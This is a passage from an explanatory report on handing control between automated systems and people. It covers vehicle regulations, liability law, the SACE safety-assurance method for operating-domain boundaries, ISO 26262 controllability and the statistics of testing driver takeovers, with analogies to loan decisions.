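The regulation lets the car override the driver in some cases, although its introduction says that the driver can override the system at any time. If the car detects that a driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or ignore that input. It may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. A driver who wakes up and wrenches the wheel towards an occupied lane may find that the car resists. That could prevent a crash, but only if the car is right about the danger. In George and colleagues' simulator study, the car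 was wrong, and drivers had to fight it to avoid a motorcyclist.

### The next UN regulation and China's standard

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved two texts that *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The other text serves countries that use a different approval system, including those where manufacturers certify their own cars.

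The new rules rely less on tests with a pass mark. Delegates were told in March that the drafts depend more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page that tracks the negotiations. This suits handoffs, because monitoring might show how drivers respond after a year of ownership, which no track test can do. It also leaves more to the judgement of the authority that reads the safety case.

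AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary from a company that sells products to carmakers, distinguishes features that need a fallback user, as at Level 3, from those that don't. The first kind must verify that the user is ready before transferring control. If the user doesn't respond, the car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", a term close to minimal risk condition. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for official guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, says the requirements state when the car must reach that condition but not how. Under the proposal, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on.

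Another proposal for the same guidance covers instructions from people such as police officers directing traffic. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the proposal would allow a car with a fallback user to respond by transferring control to that user. A hand signal could then trigger a handoff, as faded lane markings can. A robotaxi has no fallback user, so it would have to follow the officer's instructions in some other way.

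China has published a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which is due to apply to Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from 1 July 2027. 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that an automated system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. The standard specifies when the car must start a minimal risk strategy and how to carry it out. Level 3 cars must also monitor whether the driver can take over. Manufacturers must tell users the car's level, its limits and how their own role changes, both in the manual and through either the car's display or a website. Inspectors will check the manufacturer's safety processes and safety file, then confirm the results with track, road and simulation tests.

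All three sets of rules require monitoring of the person and provide for that person's failure. The lending laws have no equivalent, although a law could in principle require a lender to stop relying on an analyst whose decisions had become unreliable.

### Who is liable during the transition

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is to blame under criminal law if the car crashes seven seconds after a takeover request, which technical approval doesn't settle. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. This immunity continues after a takeover request until the user takes control or a set transition period ends, whichever comes first.

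Before authorising a feature, the government must be satisfied that the handover period gives the user enough time to prepare and take over. The car must also respond safely if the user fails to take over. A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible to the regulator for how the feature drives and can be fined or lose its authorisation.

The length of the transition period therefore affects who can be prosecuted as well as who crashes. In the invented slower group, 20% of drivers failed to take control within ten seconds, so they would lose the immunity before taking over if the transition period were that long, although the car would still have to stop safely. A driver who takes over after three seconds loses it immediately, perhaps half a minute before the steering settles. The Act gives a cautious user some reason to wait until near the end of the period, which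 could be sensible if they spend the time looking around and dangerous if they don't.

Compensation for victims follows separate rules. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when a car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An injured cyclist doesn't first have to prove that the software was faulty. The government said in June 2025 that it aimed to implement the 2024 Act in full in the second half of 2027, so courts have not yet tested how it divides responsibility.

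German law puts a more explicit duty on the driver. Under the Road Traffic Act, the driver of a highly automated car may turn away from the traffic but must remain alert enough to resume driving without delay when the car requests it. The driver must also do so without a request if obvious circumstances, such as a burst tyre, show that the system can no longer operate as intended. The law still relies on a person in driving, as it does in lending, but it doesn't let the car's safety depend entirely on that person.

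Resolving disputes about these seconds requires a record, and Regulation 157 prevents the system from switching on unless its data recorder works. The recorder must capture enough to establish how the system and the driver interacted. The record should show whether the system or the driver had control at the moment of impact, but it is unlikely to show whether the driver had understood the road ahead.

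### Humans who check little and take the blame

A law that requires human oversight can make matters worse if lawmakers assume that the human will catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green, who proposed the three tests for people working with algorithms with Chen, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government software in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies let agencies defend faulty software by pointing to the human, and shift responsibility from the people who chose the software to the employee who uses it.

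Some of the evidence on reviewers supports him. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment were as likely to follow discriminatory software as fair software. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*, the ICO spoke to 30 employers and concluded that many probably rely on solely automated recruitment decisions without realising it. That finding concerns hiring, and lenders have longer experience of regulated credit decisions, so it may overstate the problem in banks.

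In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, an operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Air France 447 is one of her examples. The Tempe case partly fits, since Uber's own safety failings contributed to the crash but only the operator was convicted. She was also at fault, because she had failed to watch the road.

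The danger is smaller in European data protection law, which holds the organisation, rather than the analyst, responsible for a breach. A company that violates Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank can still blame an analyst internally.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept much of this criticism in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) but don't conclude that the law should give up on humans. They argue that lawmakers often add a person hoping to combine the strengths of people and machines, and end up with the weaknesses of both. They want the law to regulate the human and the machine as one system instead. Lawmakers would first decide what the person is for, such as correcting errors, slowing the process down or treating the applicant with dignity, and then require the conditions needed to do that job.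 They point to established practice in railways, nuclear power and medical devices.

Regulation 157 comes fairly close to this. It specifies the warning and requires the car to check that the driver is available and to stop if the driver isn't. The ICO's draft also sets conditions for the reviewer, such as training and authority, but doesn't require evidence that reviewers who meet them make better decisions. Green would require that evidence before an agency could rely on human oversight. For a lender, this could mean showing that analysts who review the model's decisions correct more mistakes than they add, which is hard when nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

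Error rates also can't measure everything that a review is for. An applicant may value explaining her situation to someone who can change the decision, even if it stays the same. If that is the purpose of the right, a bank has to give her a real hearing, but it doesn't have to prove that its analysts make fewer errors than the model. A driver's role in a takeover has no comparable justification. The handoff happens because the car needs a driver, and it has failed if it doesn't make the journey safer.

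## How safety engineers design a handoff

UN Regulation 157 requires a car to stop safely when its driver doesn't respond, but the manufacturer still has to work out how the car will detect that it needs help and what it should do in the meantime. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026) set out a method for this in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which also covers ships, drones, farm robots and insulin pumps.

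SACE has eight stages, which together produce a safety case. Most of them concern a machine inside its operating domain. Stage 7 concerns a machine outside it because, as McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, point out, it is unrealistic to assume that a machine will always stay inside. In Stage 7, engineers need evidence for three claims:

- The machine detects when it is leaving its operating domain.
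- It stays safe while crossing the boundary.
- It follows a strategy that keeps it safe outside.

A machine can end up outside its domain while still in control in several ways. A flash flood may cover the road without warning. The boundary may be vague, as when a farm robot that can work in rain but not in snow encounters sleet. The machine may detect the boundary late or not at all, like the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Or there may be nobody available to take over, in which case carrying on alone may be the safest option.

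Engineers have to describe the conditions outside a system's operating domain as well as those inside it. Landing may be a sensible response when a drone has trouble over a field, but if a storm has blown it out to sea and it has lost contact with its base, landing would put it in the water. Hawkins and colleagues accept that engineers can analyse only the outside conditions they can imagine.

### Detecting the edge of the domain

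A machine often can't measure its boundary directly, so engineers choose a substitute measurement. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain. It has no instrument made to measure this, so it uses the sensor that controls the windscreen wipers and treats the point at which they switch to their fastest setting as the edge of its domain. The wipers reach that setting in lighter rain than the real limit, so the car hands over early.

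Using wiper speed as a substitute can still trigger unnecessary takeover requests. For example, spray from a lorry could set the wipers to full speed on a dry day. A driver who gets several such requests may start to ignore them.

Engineers also add a margin, so the machine works within a smaller domain than the one they have shown to be safe. They need it because sensors have limited accuracy, take time to produce a reading and drift as they age. A drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h might use a limit of 12 km/h. If its sensor can read 1 km/h too low and the wind can rise by 2 km/h before the next reading, the margin of 3 km/h is just enough.

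In the guidance, this drone's real boundary also includes a gust limit of 20 km/h, which the simpler rule leaves out. If the rule uses average wind speed, it would allow an unsafe flight on a day with an average of 10 km/h and gusts of 25 km/h. A margin on one measurement protects against high values of another only if the two rise together, and the engineers would need evidence that they do.

Some domains have gaps in the middle. Hawkins and colleagues describe software that detects tumours in scans of patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, the only ages in its training data. A patient of 55 is outside the domain, but a check of only the minimum and maximum ages would accept the scan.

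Engineers must check how well the machine detects the boundary of its domain in four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering the domain. In each, the machine may detect the boundary too early or too late, detect one that isn't there, miss one that is, or keep its result for too long or too short a time. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so engineers may also need simulation and analysis.

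### Crossing the boundary

Stage 7 uses a model with four states, defined by whether the machine is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its domain. The table shows how Hawkins and colleagues assess the moves between these states, where "person" means non-autonomous operation.

| From | To machine, inside | To machine, outside | To person, inside | To person, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
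| Machine, inside | – | Higher risk; should be temporary | Safe if the person takes over in time | Safe if the person takes over in time |
| Machine, outside | Should be safe | – | Should be safe | Should be safe |
| Person, inside | Normal | Should never happen | – | Should be safe |
| Person, outside | Normal | Should never happen | Should be safe | – |

In the roadworks example, a car that detects the roadworks early hands over while the road is still clear, and the driver steers into the unmarked lanes, so the car never drives itself outside its domain. If it detects them late, it is still driving itself when it enters the roadworks, and the driver has to take over among the cones.

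In the table, the condition about taking over in time applies only to handoffs that start inside the domain. A handoff that starts outside is rated as safe because it ends a risky period of autonomous operation. But the person may then have less time and face worse conditions, so engineers should require a timely takeover in both cases. They should also check that a person can cope outside the domain at all, since thick fog can block a driver's view as well as a camera's.

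In both of the moves that should never happen, a machine starts operating autonomously outside its domain. For example, a driver might press the button on a minor road while the car's map wrongly places it on the motorway alongside. Hawkins and colleagues attribute such moves to an error in detection or processing. A machine can't prevent a flash flood, but it can stay off when it is outside its domain, and a person is already in control while it checks where it is.

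One example of a difficult handoff is a ship that can navigate by itself if the channel is wide enough. As the width varies, the ship may hand control to the crew and take it back many times. Leaving the ship in control where the channel is too narrow is dangerous, but handing over in a wide channel can also be dangerous if the crew isn't ready.

Hawkins and colleagues call rapid changes between inside and outside "flip-flopping". They suggest treating the machine as outside for a minimum period, or using hysteresis, which means setting a stricter limit for resuming control than for giving it up. The example below uses invented widths and limits for a ship that can safely steer itself in channels at least 200 metres wide.

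| Minute | Measured width | Who steers with one limit at 200 m | Who steers if the ship hands over below 220 m and resumes above 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 m | Ship | Ship |
| 2 | 205 m | Ship | Crew |
| 3 | 195 m | Crew | Crew |
| 4 | 204 m | Ship | Crew |
| 5 | 198 m | Crew | Crew |
| 6 | 207 m | Ship | Crew |
| 7 | 230 m | Ship | Crew |
| 8 | 265 m | Ship | Ship |

With one limit, the ship hands control to the crew twice, for a minute each time, and may take it back before they understand the situation. With two limits, it hands over control only once, but the crew has to steer for six minutes instead of a total of two.

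Even the wider margin gives the crew only about a minute before the channel becomes too narrow. If they need five minutes to prepare, a ship moving at 10 knots has to find the narrow stretch on its chart and alert them about 1.5 km before reaching it. It could also avoid the handoff by taking a route with wider channels.

### Staying safe outside the domain

A minimum risk strategy is a plan for what the machine should do once it leaves its domain. It is broader than a minimal risk condition because it may be a set of behaviours rather than a stop. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep should rise. A satellite that loses contact with the ground can turn its solar panels to the sun, point its antenna at the Earth and wait for commands.

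Road vehicles are harder to plan for because a car can't get out of bad weather on its own and has to protect other road users as well as its passengers. The plan may include handing over to a person where possible. McDermid and colleagues say Stage 7 covers cases where handing back control is "impracticable or unethical". Handing control to a distracted driver one second before a crash would be both.

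For some problems, the system should limit the conditions it operates in instead of handing control to a person. If a driverless shuttle's long-range sensors fail, it can continue at low speed using its short-range ones. Suppose these see 40 metres ahead, the shuttle takes half a second to respond and it brakes at 4 m/s². It can then stop within that distance from speeds up to about 58 km/h, at which it travels 8 metres before braking and 32 metres while braking.

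Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a car that meets emergency roadworks could slow down and keep driving, or keep its speed but only steer within the lane and leave the rest to the driver. It could also slow down and leave part of the task to the driver. Leaving part of the task to the driver creates a risk of mode confusion, and Regulation 157 doesn't allow a car to switch from automated driving to a driver assistance feature by itself. Slowing down alone avoids that problem, but only if the car can still find its way without lane markings.

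The choice of strategy depends on how much risk is acceptable and to whom. Hawkins and colleagues note that engineers usually judge the risk of an autonomous car, while its occupants and other road users bear it. They want engineers to document and communicate the basis for that judgement. Doing so makes the judgement easier to challenge, but doesn't give the people at risk a say in it.

### Five problems with handing over to a person

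Hawkins and colleagues name five problems that engineers must consider before they rely on a person: time, monitoring, competence, unsafe override and unclear authority. They mostly leave the solutions to the designer, and every solution has a drawback.

People need time to understand a situation as well as to react to it. The guidance cites a simulator study by Merat and colleagues in which drivers took roughly 35 seconds to steady the car. Designers can give drivers earlier notice. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a car that simulates the results of its own decisions and looks for situations it couldn't handle. It would then warn the driver sooner or choose a different plan that avoids the handoff. The paper presents a design and a proposed study, but no results. Predictions are less reliable further ahead,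 so earlier warnings are likely to include more false alarms.

Monitoring is dull, and people who do it often miss the moment when they should step in. That moment is even harder to spot for a remote operator, who sees only what the machine transmits. A Level 3 car avoids this problem by detecting when it is reaching the limits of what it can handle and alerting the driver, but if it fails to detect them, nobody may be watching.

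In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) advise designers to give anyone who has to monitor a machine both the ability and the time to intervene. A company with remote operators needs more staff to do this. If one operator can properly watch four vehicles instead of 20, a fleet of 1,000 needs 250 operators on shift instead of 50.

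Skills fade without practice, as Bainbridge argued. Hawkins and colleagues think it is unrealistic in many situations to expect people to maintain their skills and certificates as airline pilots do. A shipping company can pay for its crew to practise on a simulator. For ordinary motorists, designers can instead make the task easier by having the car handle sudden hazards until the driver is in control, as Mercedes-Benz did with Drive Pilot. The car then needs backup equipment, which helped to make such systems expensive.

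An unsafe override occurs when a person misunderstands what a safely behaving machine is doing, takes control, and makes things worse. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend a display that shows the machine's decision, the reason for it, and its confidence level. But reading an explanation takes time and attention, which a driver in traffic may not have.

The designer could instead let the machine resist the override. Jalaeian and colleagues oppose this, saying people must always be able to take full control. They point to the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought it. Two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Yet Regulation 157 allows a car to weaken a driver's steering input that is about to cause a collision.

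Which side is right in this disagreement depends on how often the machine is correct when it and the person conflict. If wrongly blocking a person does as much harm as wrongly letting the person act, blocking helps only when the machine is correct in more than half of the cases it blocks. That share is hard to estimate from the machine's overall record, because people often override the machine when it has made a mistake.

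Authority is unclear when nobody can tell whether the person or the machine is in charge, or at what moment control passes between them. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend that the display always show the machine's current mode, what it does in that mode and what will make it change. Designers can also require the person to accept control with one explicit action. Enforcing this strictly could delay the handoff, since the driver may already be steering while the car waits for confirmation. Even when it is clear who has control, that person may not understand the situation, as happened with the crew of Air France 447.

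Jalaeian and colleagues drew their recommendations from 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners. They say the recommendations still need empirical testing, so a designer can't yet know how much safer they make a handoff.

### How much engineers may rely on the driver

Car engineers already have a way to decide how much to rely on a driver when something breaks. ISO 26262, the main standard for hazards caused by malfunctions in cars, includes a rating called controllability, which measures how well drivers can avoid harm by reacting in time. The classes run from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*).

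According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, the standard's class C2 means that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. In the earlier example with a 10-second time budget, about 99% of the faster group took over in time and avoided a crash, but only 78% of the slower group did. A carmaker whose customers resembled the slower group could not claim C2 for that handoff.

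Controllability affects how reliable the car's parts must be. Engineers also rate how severe the harm could be, up to S3, and how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, up to E4. A steering failure rated S3, E4 and C2 totals 9. With C3 it totals 10, the maximum, which triggers the standard's strictest requirements, known as ASIL D.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) argues that controllability will generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be unable to control it, for example through disability or a lack of driver training. These reasons fit a driverless taxi better than a Level 3 car, whose user must be able to drive. But a driver absorbed in a film may also be unable to correct a steering fault in time. If engineers assume C3, they have to make the car safe without the driver's help,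 which is one reason it needs backup systems.

At Levels 4 and 5 there is no driver to rate, so Shinde and colleagues propose rating the car's ability to reach a safe state by itself, from T0 for a seamless backup to T3 for no workable fallback. They also compare the fallback engineers designed with what the car can achieve in a particular place.

Suppose a truck's design earns T1 because the truck can pull onto the hard shoulder. On a stretch where the shoulder is blocked, the truck can only stop in its lane, which might earn T2. The company must then qualify its claim, gather more evidence or exclude such stretches from the operating domain.

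The rating uses the lower end of the range of statistical uncertainty, not the observed success rate. If a truck made 30 successful test stops out of 30, its success rate would count as only about 90%, as with the 30 drivers who all took over in time. Shinde and colleagues propose their scale as a supplement to the standard but don't set pass marks, so two companies could give the same truck different ratings.

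ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers a car that works as designed but misinterprets the road, which ISO 26262 does not. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, written for the US road safety regulator, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the standard's forerunner to a generic Level 3 motorway system. They looked for hazard triggers in the driver's recognition, judgement and actions, as well as in the cameras, radar, maps and software.

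The method also covers foreseeable misuse. A carmaker can predict that some drivers will fall asleep or hold a phone even if the manual forbids it, so its engineers have to plan for this behavior. Measures against misuse can also inconvenience careful drivers. For example, a camera that detects sleeping drivers may raise the alarm for one who is sitting still.

For process plants, Bainbridge's rule that failures developing within seconds need an automatic response is a stricter test than C2. It rules out relying on the operator to respond to these failures, even if most operators would react correctly.

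### What the guidance leaves open

SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". In the earlier example, handing over to the faster group led to 55 crashes in 10,000 requests, and the guidance has no threshold for deciding whether that is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues describe a consultation by the UK's Law Commission that offered the public three standards for automated cars:

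- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who doesn't cause accidents
- safer than the average driver.

None won a majority. Without an agreed standard, two manufacturers could follow the same steps and reach different conclusions about the same handoff.

The guidance also covers only work done before a machine enters service. Engineers must consider how its sensors will age and how its users may lose their skills, but checking whether this happens is part of a separate process. SACE focuses on one machine at a time, so a robotaxi company could complete a safety case for its car and still overlook a shortage of remote agents when hundreds of cars need help at once.

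### A loan application unlike the training data

Hawkins and colleagues wrote about machines that can cause physical harm. They don't discuss lending, so the following application of their four states to a lender's model extends their work.

| | Applicant like those in the training data | Applicant unlike them |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides | Normal automatic decision | Unsafe: the score may mean nothing |
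| Analyst decides | Ordinary review | Referral of an unfamiliar case |

Suppose a lender trained its model on students with low incomes and homeowners with high incomes. A student then applies who earns 4,000 a month from her own business. Her income is within the range of the training data, and the data includes students, but none of them earned that much. A check of minimum and maximum values won't detect this gap.

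The lender needs a substitute measurement, such as the number of past borrowers who resemble the applicant. It might refer any applicant with fewer than 50 such borrowers to an analyst. If 8% of similar borrowers default, 50 of them provide only about four defaults to learn from, so a cautious lender would set the limit higher. A limit of 500 would provide about 40 defaults, but it would also send more applications to analysts, just as a wider margin gives the ship's crew more steering to do.

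A lender can check an application before the model scores it, so the model doesn't have to operate outside its domain even briefly, whereas a car may already be among the cones when it detects roadworks. Detection matters more in lending in one respect, because it is the only step at which the lender can catch the problem before a decision. An unusual applicant produces no physical warning like a bump or a skid.

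Lending has a close equivalent of the move that should never happen. Suppose a bank promises an answer within ten days and programs its system to let the model decide any referral that nobody has reviewed by then. The model can't assess the student's application, so the system sends it to an analyst. The application waits in a long queue until the deadline passes, then returns to the model. The bank should instead extend the deadline or alert a supervisor.

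Rapid switching can also happen in lending if an applicant resubmits the form with slightly different figures. A small change in stated income could move the application from referral to automatic approval. The lender can prevent this by keeping later versions of the application with the analyst until the analyst decides, much as the guidance suggests treating a machine as outside its domain for a minimum period.

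Because the case can wait, three of the design duties below fall away or change in lending. The other four carry over.

| Duty in a car | In lending |
|---|---|
| Describe conditions outside the domain | Carries over: new occupations, unusual combinations, a recession |
| Start the handoff early enough for the driver | Mostly falls away, except for urgent loans |
| Keep driving safely during the handoff | Falls away: the application is on hold |
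| Check that the person is alert at that moment | Becomes a matter of staffing and workload |
| Keep the person competent | Carries over: analysts need practice and feedback on unusual cases |
| Make clear who has authority | Carries over: no automatic decision while the analyst has the file |
| Decide who may bear the risk | Carries over: the applicant bears the cost of a wrong refusal |

The lender's minimum risk strategy of holding the application resembles one of Hawkins and colleagues' medical examples. An insulin pump that loses its link to the patient's records may keep the infusion rate unchanged until the link returns or a health professional acts. Holding the rate is safe only while the patient's needs stay the same. A loan application can usually wait longer, but a hold without a time limit has the same effect on the applicant as a refusal, and the lender may not record it as one.

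## How a handoff is tested

Engineers can test three parts of a handoff separately: whether the system requests it at the right moment, whether the person responds well enough, and whether the outcome is safe if the person doesn't respond. A single test drive may not distinguish between them. If a car requests a handoff two seconds late and an alert test driver still takes over safely, the drive looks like a success, although a slower owner might have crashed.

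### Whether the request comes at the right moment

The four boundary situations and three kinds of detection error that Hawkins and colleagues describe make 12 combinations to test.

The table applies them to a car that can drive itself in up to 10 mm of rain an hour. The car issues a takeover request at 8 mm an hour, and the driver can switch self-driving on again once the rain has stayed below 6 mm an hour for two minutes. The limits and tests are invented.

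| | Timing | Accuracy | Holding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching from inside | Rain builds up slowly. The driver must have time to take over before it reaches 10 mm. | A lorry sprays the sensor on a dry day. The car should not issue a request. | The sensor updates slowly. The car must not rely on an old, low reading. |
| Crossing | A cloudburst takes the rain from 2 mm to 20 mm in seconds. Engineers measure the delay before the request. | Dirt covers part of the sensor. The car must still detect the heavy rain. | The rain pauses for five seconds. The car must not cancel its request. |
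| Approaching from outside | The rain eases slowly. The car must not offer to drive too early. | The car spends three minutes in a tunnel during a storm. It must not treat the rain as over. | The rain stops. The car should be available after two minutes, not 20. |
| Re-entering | The driver presses the button after one minute. The car must stay off. | The sensor has failed and reads zero. The car must stay off. | Showers come and go. Control must not change hands every few minutes. |

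Some of these errors are only a nuisance, such as when a car stays unavailable for 20 minutes after the rain stops. Hawkins and colleagues want engineers to identify the hazardous errors and show that the design deals with them.

Each cell of the table stands for many possible tests, because the car's limits depend on more than rain. Suppose they also depend on visibility, daylight, speed, the curve of the road and the state of the lane markings. If each of these six conditions has ten possible values, there are a million combinations. Running all 12 tests on each combination, at two minutes per test, would take about 46 years without a break. Engineers could instead cover every pair of values from different conditions, which might take little more than 100 combinations. But those tests could miss a failure that occurs only when rain, low sun and worn markings coincide.

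Simulation lets engineers test more combinations of conditions, including ones too rare or dangerous to stage. For example, a carmaker can simulate thousands of cloudbursts without waiting for real ones. The results are useful only if the simulated rain affects the sensors as real rain does. Engineers can partly address this problem by connecting real components, such as the car's rain sensor, to the simulation.

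The United Nations regulation on lane keeping allows simulation for scenarios that are hard to create, but simulation cannot replace the required track and road tests. The approval body may compare simulation results with track results. UN News reports that virtual test tools must also meet credibility criteria under the UN's newer rules for automated driving.

A safety case needs an argument that the tests were sufficient and trustworthy, as well as a list of passed tests. Hawkins and colleagues require this argument in the verification stage of their guidance, which they revised in July 2026. Engineers have to justify their coverage of the operating domain and of edge cases, which are unlikely events with serious consequences. They also log who did each test, what went wrong and how they fixed it.

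### Whether drivers respond well enough

The people in a test should resemble the people who will use the car. Participants in the simulator study by George and colleagues were 23 to 36 years old, came from one university's students and researchers, and could not wear glasses under the virtual reality headset. George and colleagues say that using such a uniform group limits how far the results apply to other people. A carmaker testing its own handoff would need to include older drivers, inexperienced drivers and people who wear glasses.

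The request should also be unexpected. George and colleagues changed the motorcyclist's position from drive to drive so that participants couldn't learn where the danger would appear. But every automated drive contained a failure, so participants could learn to expect one. This suited a study of how drivers experience control, but a test of surprise can use each person only once. The carmaker could tell people they are rating the car's comfort, let them use it for several days, and then issue an urgent request on a test track.

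Suppose 300 drivers each get one request to take over, and all of them respond well. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is 0.99%, so the carmaker can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of drivers gives approximately the same upper limit.

If some drivers fail, the carmaker needs a larger sample to support the same claim.

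| Drivers who fail | Drivers needed to show a failure rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The carmaker has to choose the sample size before the test. If it kept adding drivers until the results looked good, the 95% confidence level would no longer hold. A small sample is also risky for a carmaker with a good design. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half the limit, a sample of 300 drivers has a 78% chance of including at least one failure.

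Testing 30 drivers ten times each can miss failures that testing 300 drivers once each would probably catch. Suppose that 2% of drivers would never respond and everyone else always would. A group of 30 has a 55% chance of including none of the 2%, in which case all 300 trials succeed and the failure rate appears to be below 1%. A group of 300 has only a 0.2% chance of including none of them.

The carmaker can use the same sample to set an upper limit on response time for nearly all drivers. If the slowest of 299 drivers takes 8.4 seconds, the carmaker can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of similar drivers would respond within that time. This works only if the results include any drivers who never respond.

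One group of drivers can still fail more often than the overall rate. If only 30 of the 300 drivers are over 70, that is too few to learn much about that age group, even if all 30 succeed. The carmaker would need about 300 drivers over 70 to show that their failure rate is below 1%. A test of willing, sober and rested participants, however large, can't show how a drunk or exhausted owner would respond.

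Researchers also have to define failure before they start. The definition should cover takeover time and the half minute afterward, when steering may still be unsteady.

Regulation 157 gives much less detail about testing people than about testing the car. It gives testing with "real end users" as one example of how a manufacturer might validate its system, but doesn't set a number of participants there. A manufacturer could therefore present a much smaller study than these calculations suggest is needed.

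### Whether the car is safe without the driver

Most of the regulation's track tests check that the car can drive. The approval body conducts or witnesses them on a closed road, with dummy vehicles and pedestrians where necessary. The car must stay in its lane, follow a vehicle that brakes hard, and avoid stationary obstacles and vehicles that cut in. It must also detect other road users at the range the manufacturer declared, and it must not brake violently for a manhole lid. If the car can change lanes, it must do so safely, including during a stopping manoeuvre.

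In one test, the vehicle in front swerves away and reveals a stationary obstacle. Drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment faced a similar situation, but in this test the car has to avoid the crash by itself.

The approval body chooses the test speeds and distances, and must include difficult cases and some unavoidable collisions. Under one method in the regulation's guidance, a case is difficult if preventing the crash requires braking at 5 m/s² or more, and unavoidable if it requires more than 7.6 m/s². For a car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes without delay, an obstacle appearing between 18 and 28 metres ahead would be a difficult case.

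The case of an unresponsive driver is on a list of additional checks rather than among the numbered scenarios in these tests. The manufacturer must demonstrate compliance in its safety assessment, and the approval body verifies it during the track and road tests. The table shows an invented run in which the tester ignores a request to take over at 60 km/h.

| Time | What the car does | What the tester checks |
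|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Starts the request and stops the film | The display stops at once |
| 3.5 s | Vibrates the seat | The warning becomes stronger within 4 seconds |
| 10.3 s | Switches on the hazard lights and brakes at 3.5 m/s² | Braking starts after at least 10 seconds, at no more than 4 m/s² |
| 15.1 s | Stops | The hazard lights stay on |
| Afterwards | Stays off when the tester presses the button | The system needs a restart first |

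A car that began its stopping manoeuvre nine seconds after the takeover request would fail, even if it stopped safely, unless a severe fault had caused the request. Testers also check what happens when the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat.

Engineers may create faults artificially to test how a system responds. The approval body must simulate a fault in at least one component, but the regulation excludes tests of several failures at once. The tests therefore wouldn't show what happens if a camera and part of the braking system fail together.

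A closed-track test also can't show how often another driver would hit the stopped car. The UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* lists three kinds of evidence for the requirement to declare what triggers a takeover request: an audit of the safety documents, a physical check of the controls and warnings, and a demonstration drive. None of them shows how often a stop in a live lane leads to a crash.

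Once the car has passed the track tests, it goes on public roads. Road testing normally includes at least five hours in heavy congestion and, if the car's domain allows, ten hours in free-flowing traffic. The road tests can also end after 16 hours if the car has met every mandatory scenario. Testers must override the system with the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, and try to switch it on in a town and on an unsuitable stretch of motorway.

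The test routes must take the car close to the limits of its domain, but many typical causes of a handoff are only recommended scenarios. These include roadworks, toll stations, the end of the motorway and an approaching emergency vehicle. If the testers don't encounter one of these, the manufacturer may be able to submit documents instead.

The road tests are too short to estimate how often handoffs fail. If a car issued one takeover request an hour for 16 hours and every handoff went well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%. The tests can reveal a serious design fault, but evidence about rare failures has to come from larger studies or from cars in service.

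### A mathematical check on driver alerts

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system has a certain property in every case the model covers. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) applies related methods to a system that tries to keep drivers attentive before they need to take over.

Eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch record the driver's gaze, heart rate and sweating. A neural network uses these data and data from the car to predict whether the driver would respond to a request to take over, how quickly, and how well they would then drive. In earlier tests, its accuracy on these three predictions was 96%, 93% and 83%. The system uses the predictions and the car's speed to classify the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A controller then decides which alerts to use and whether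 to slow the car down.

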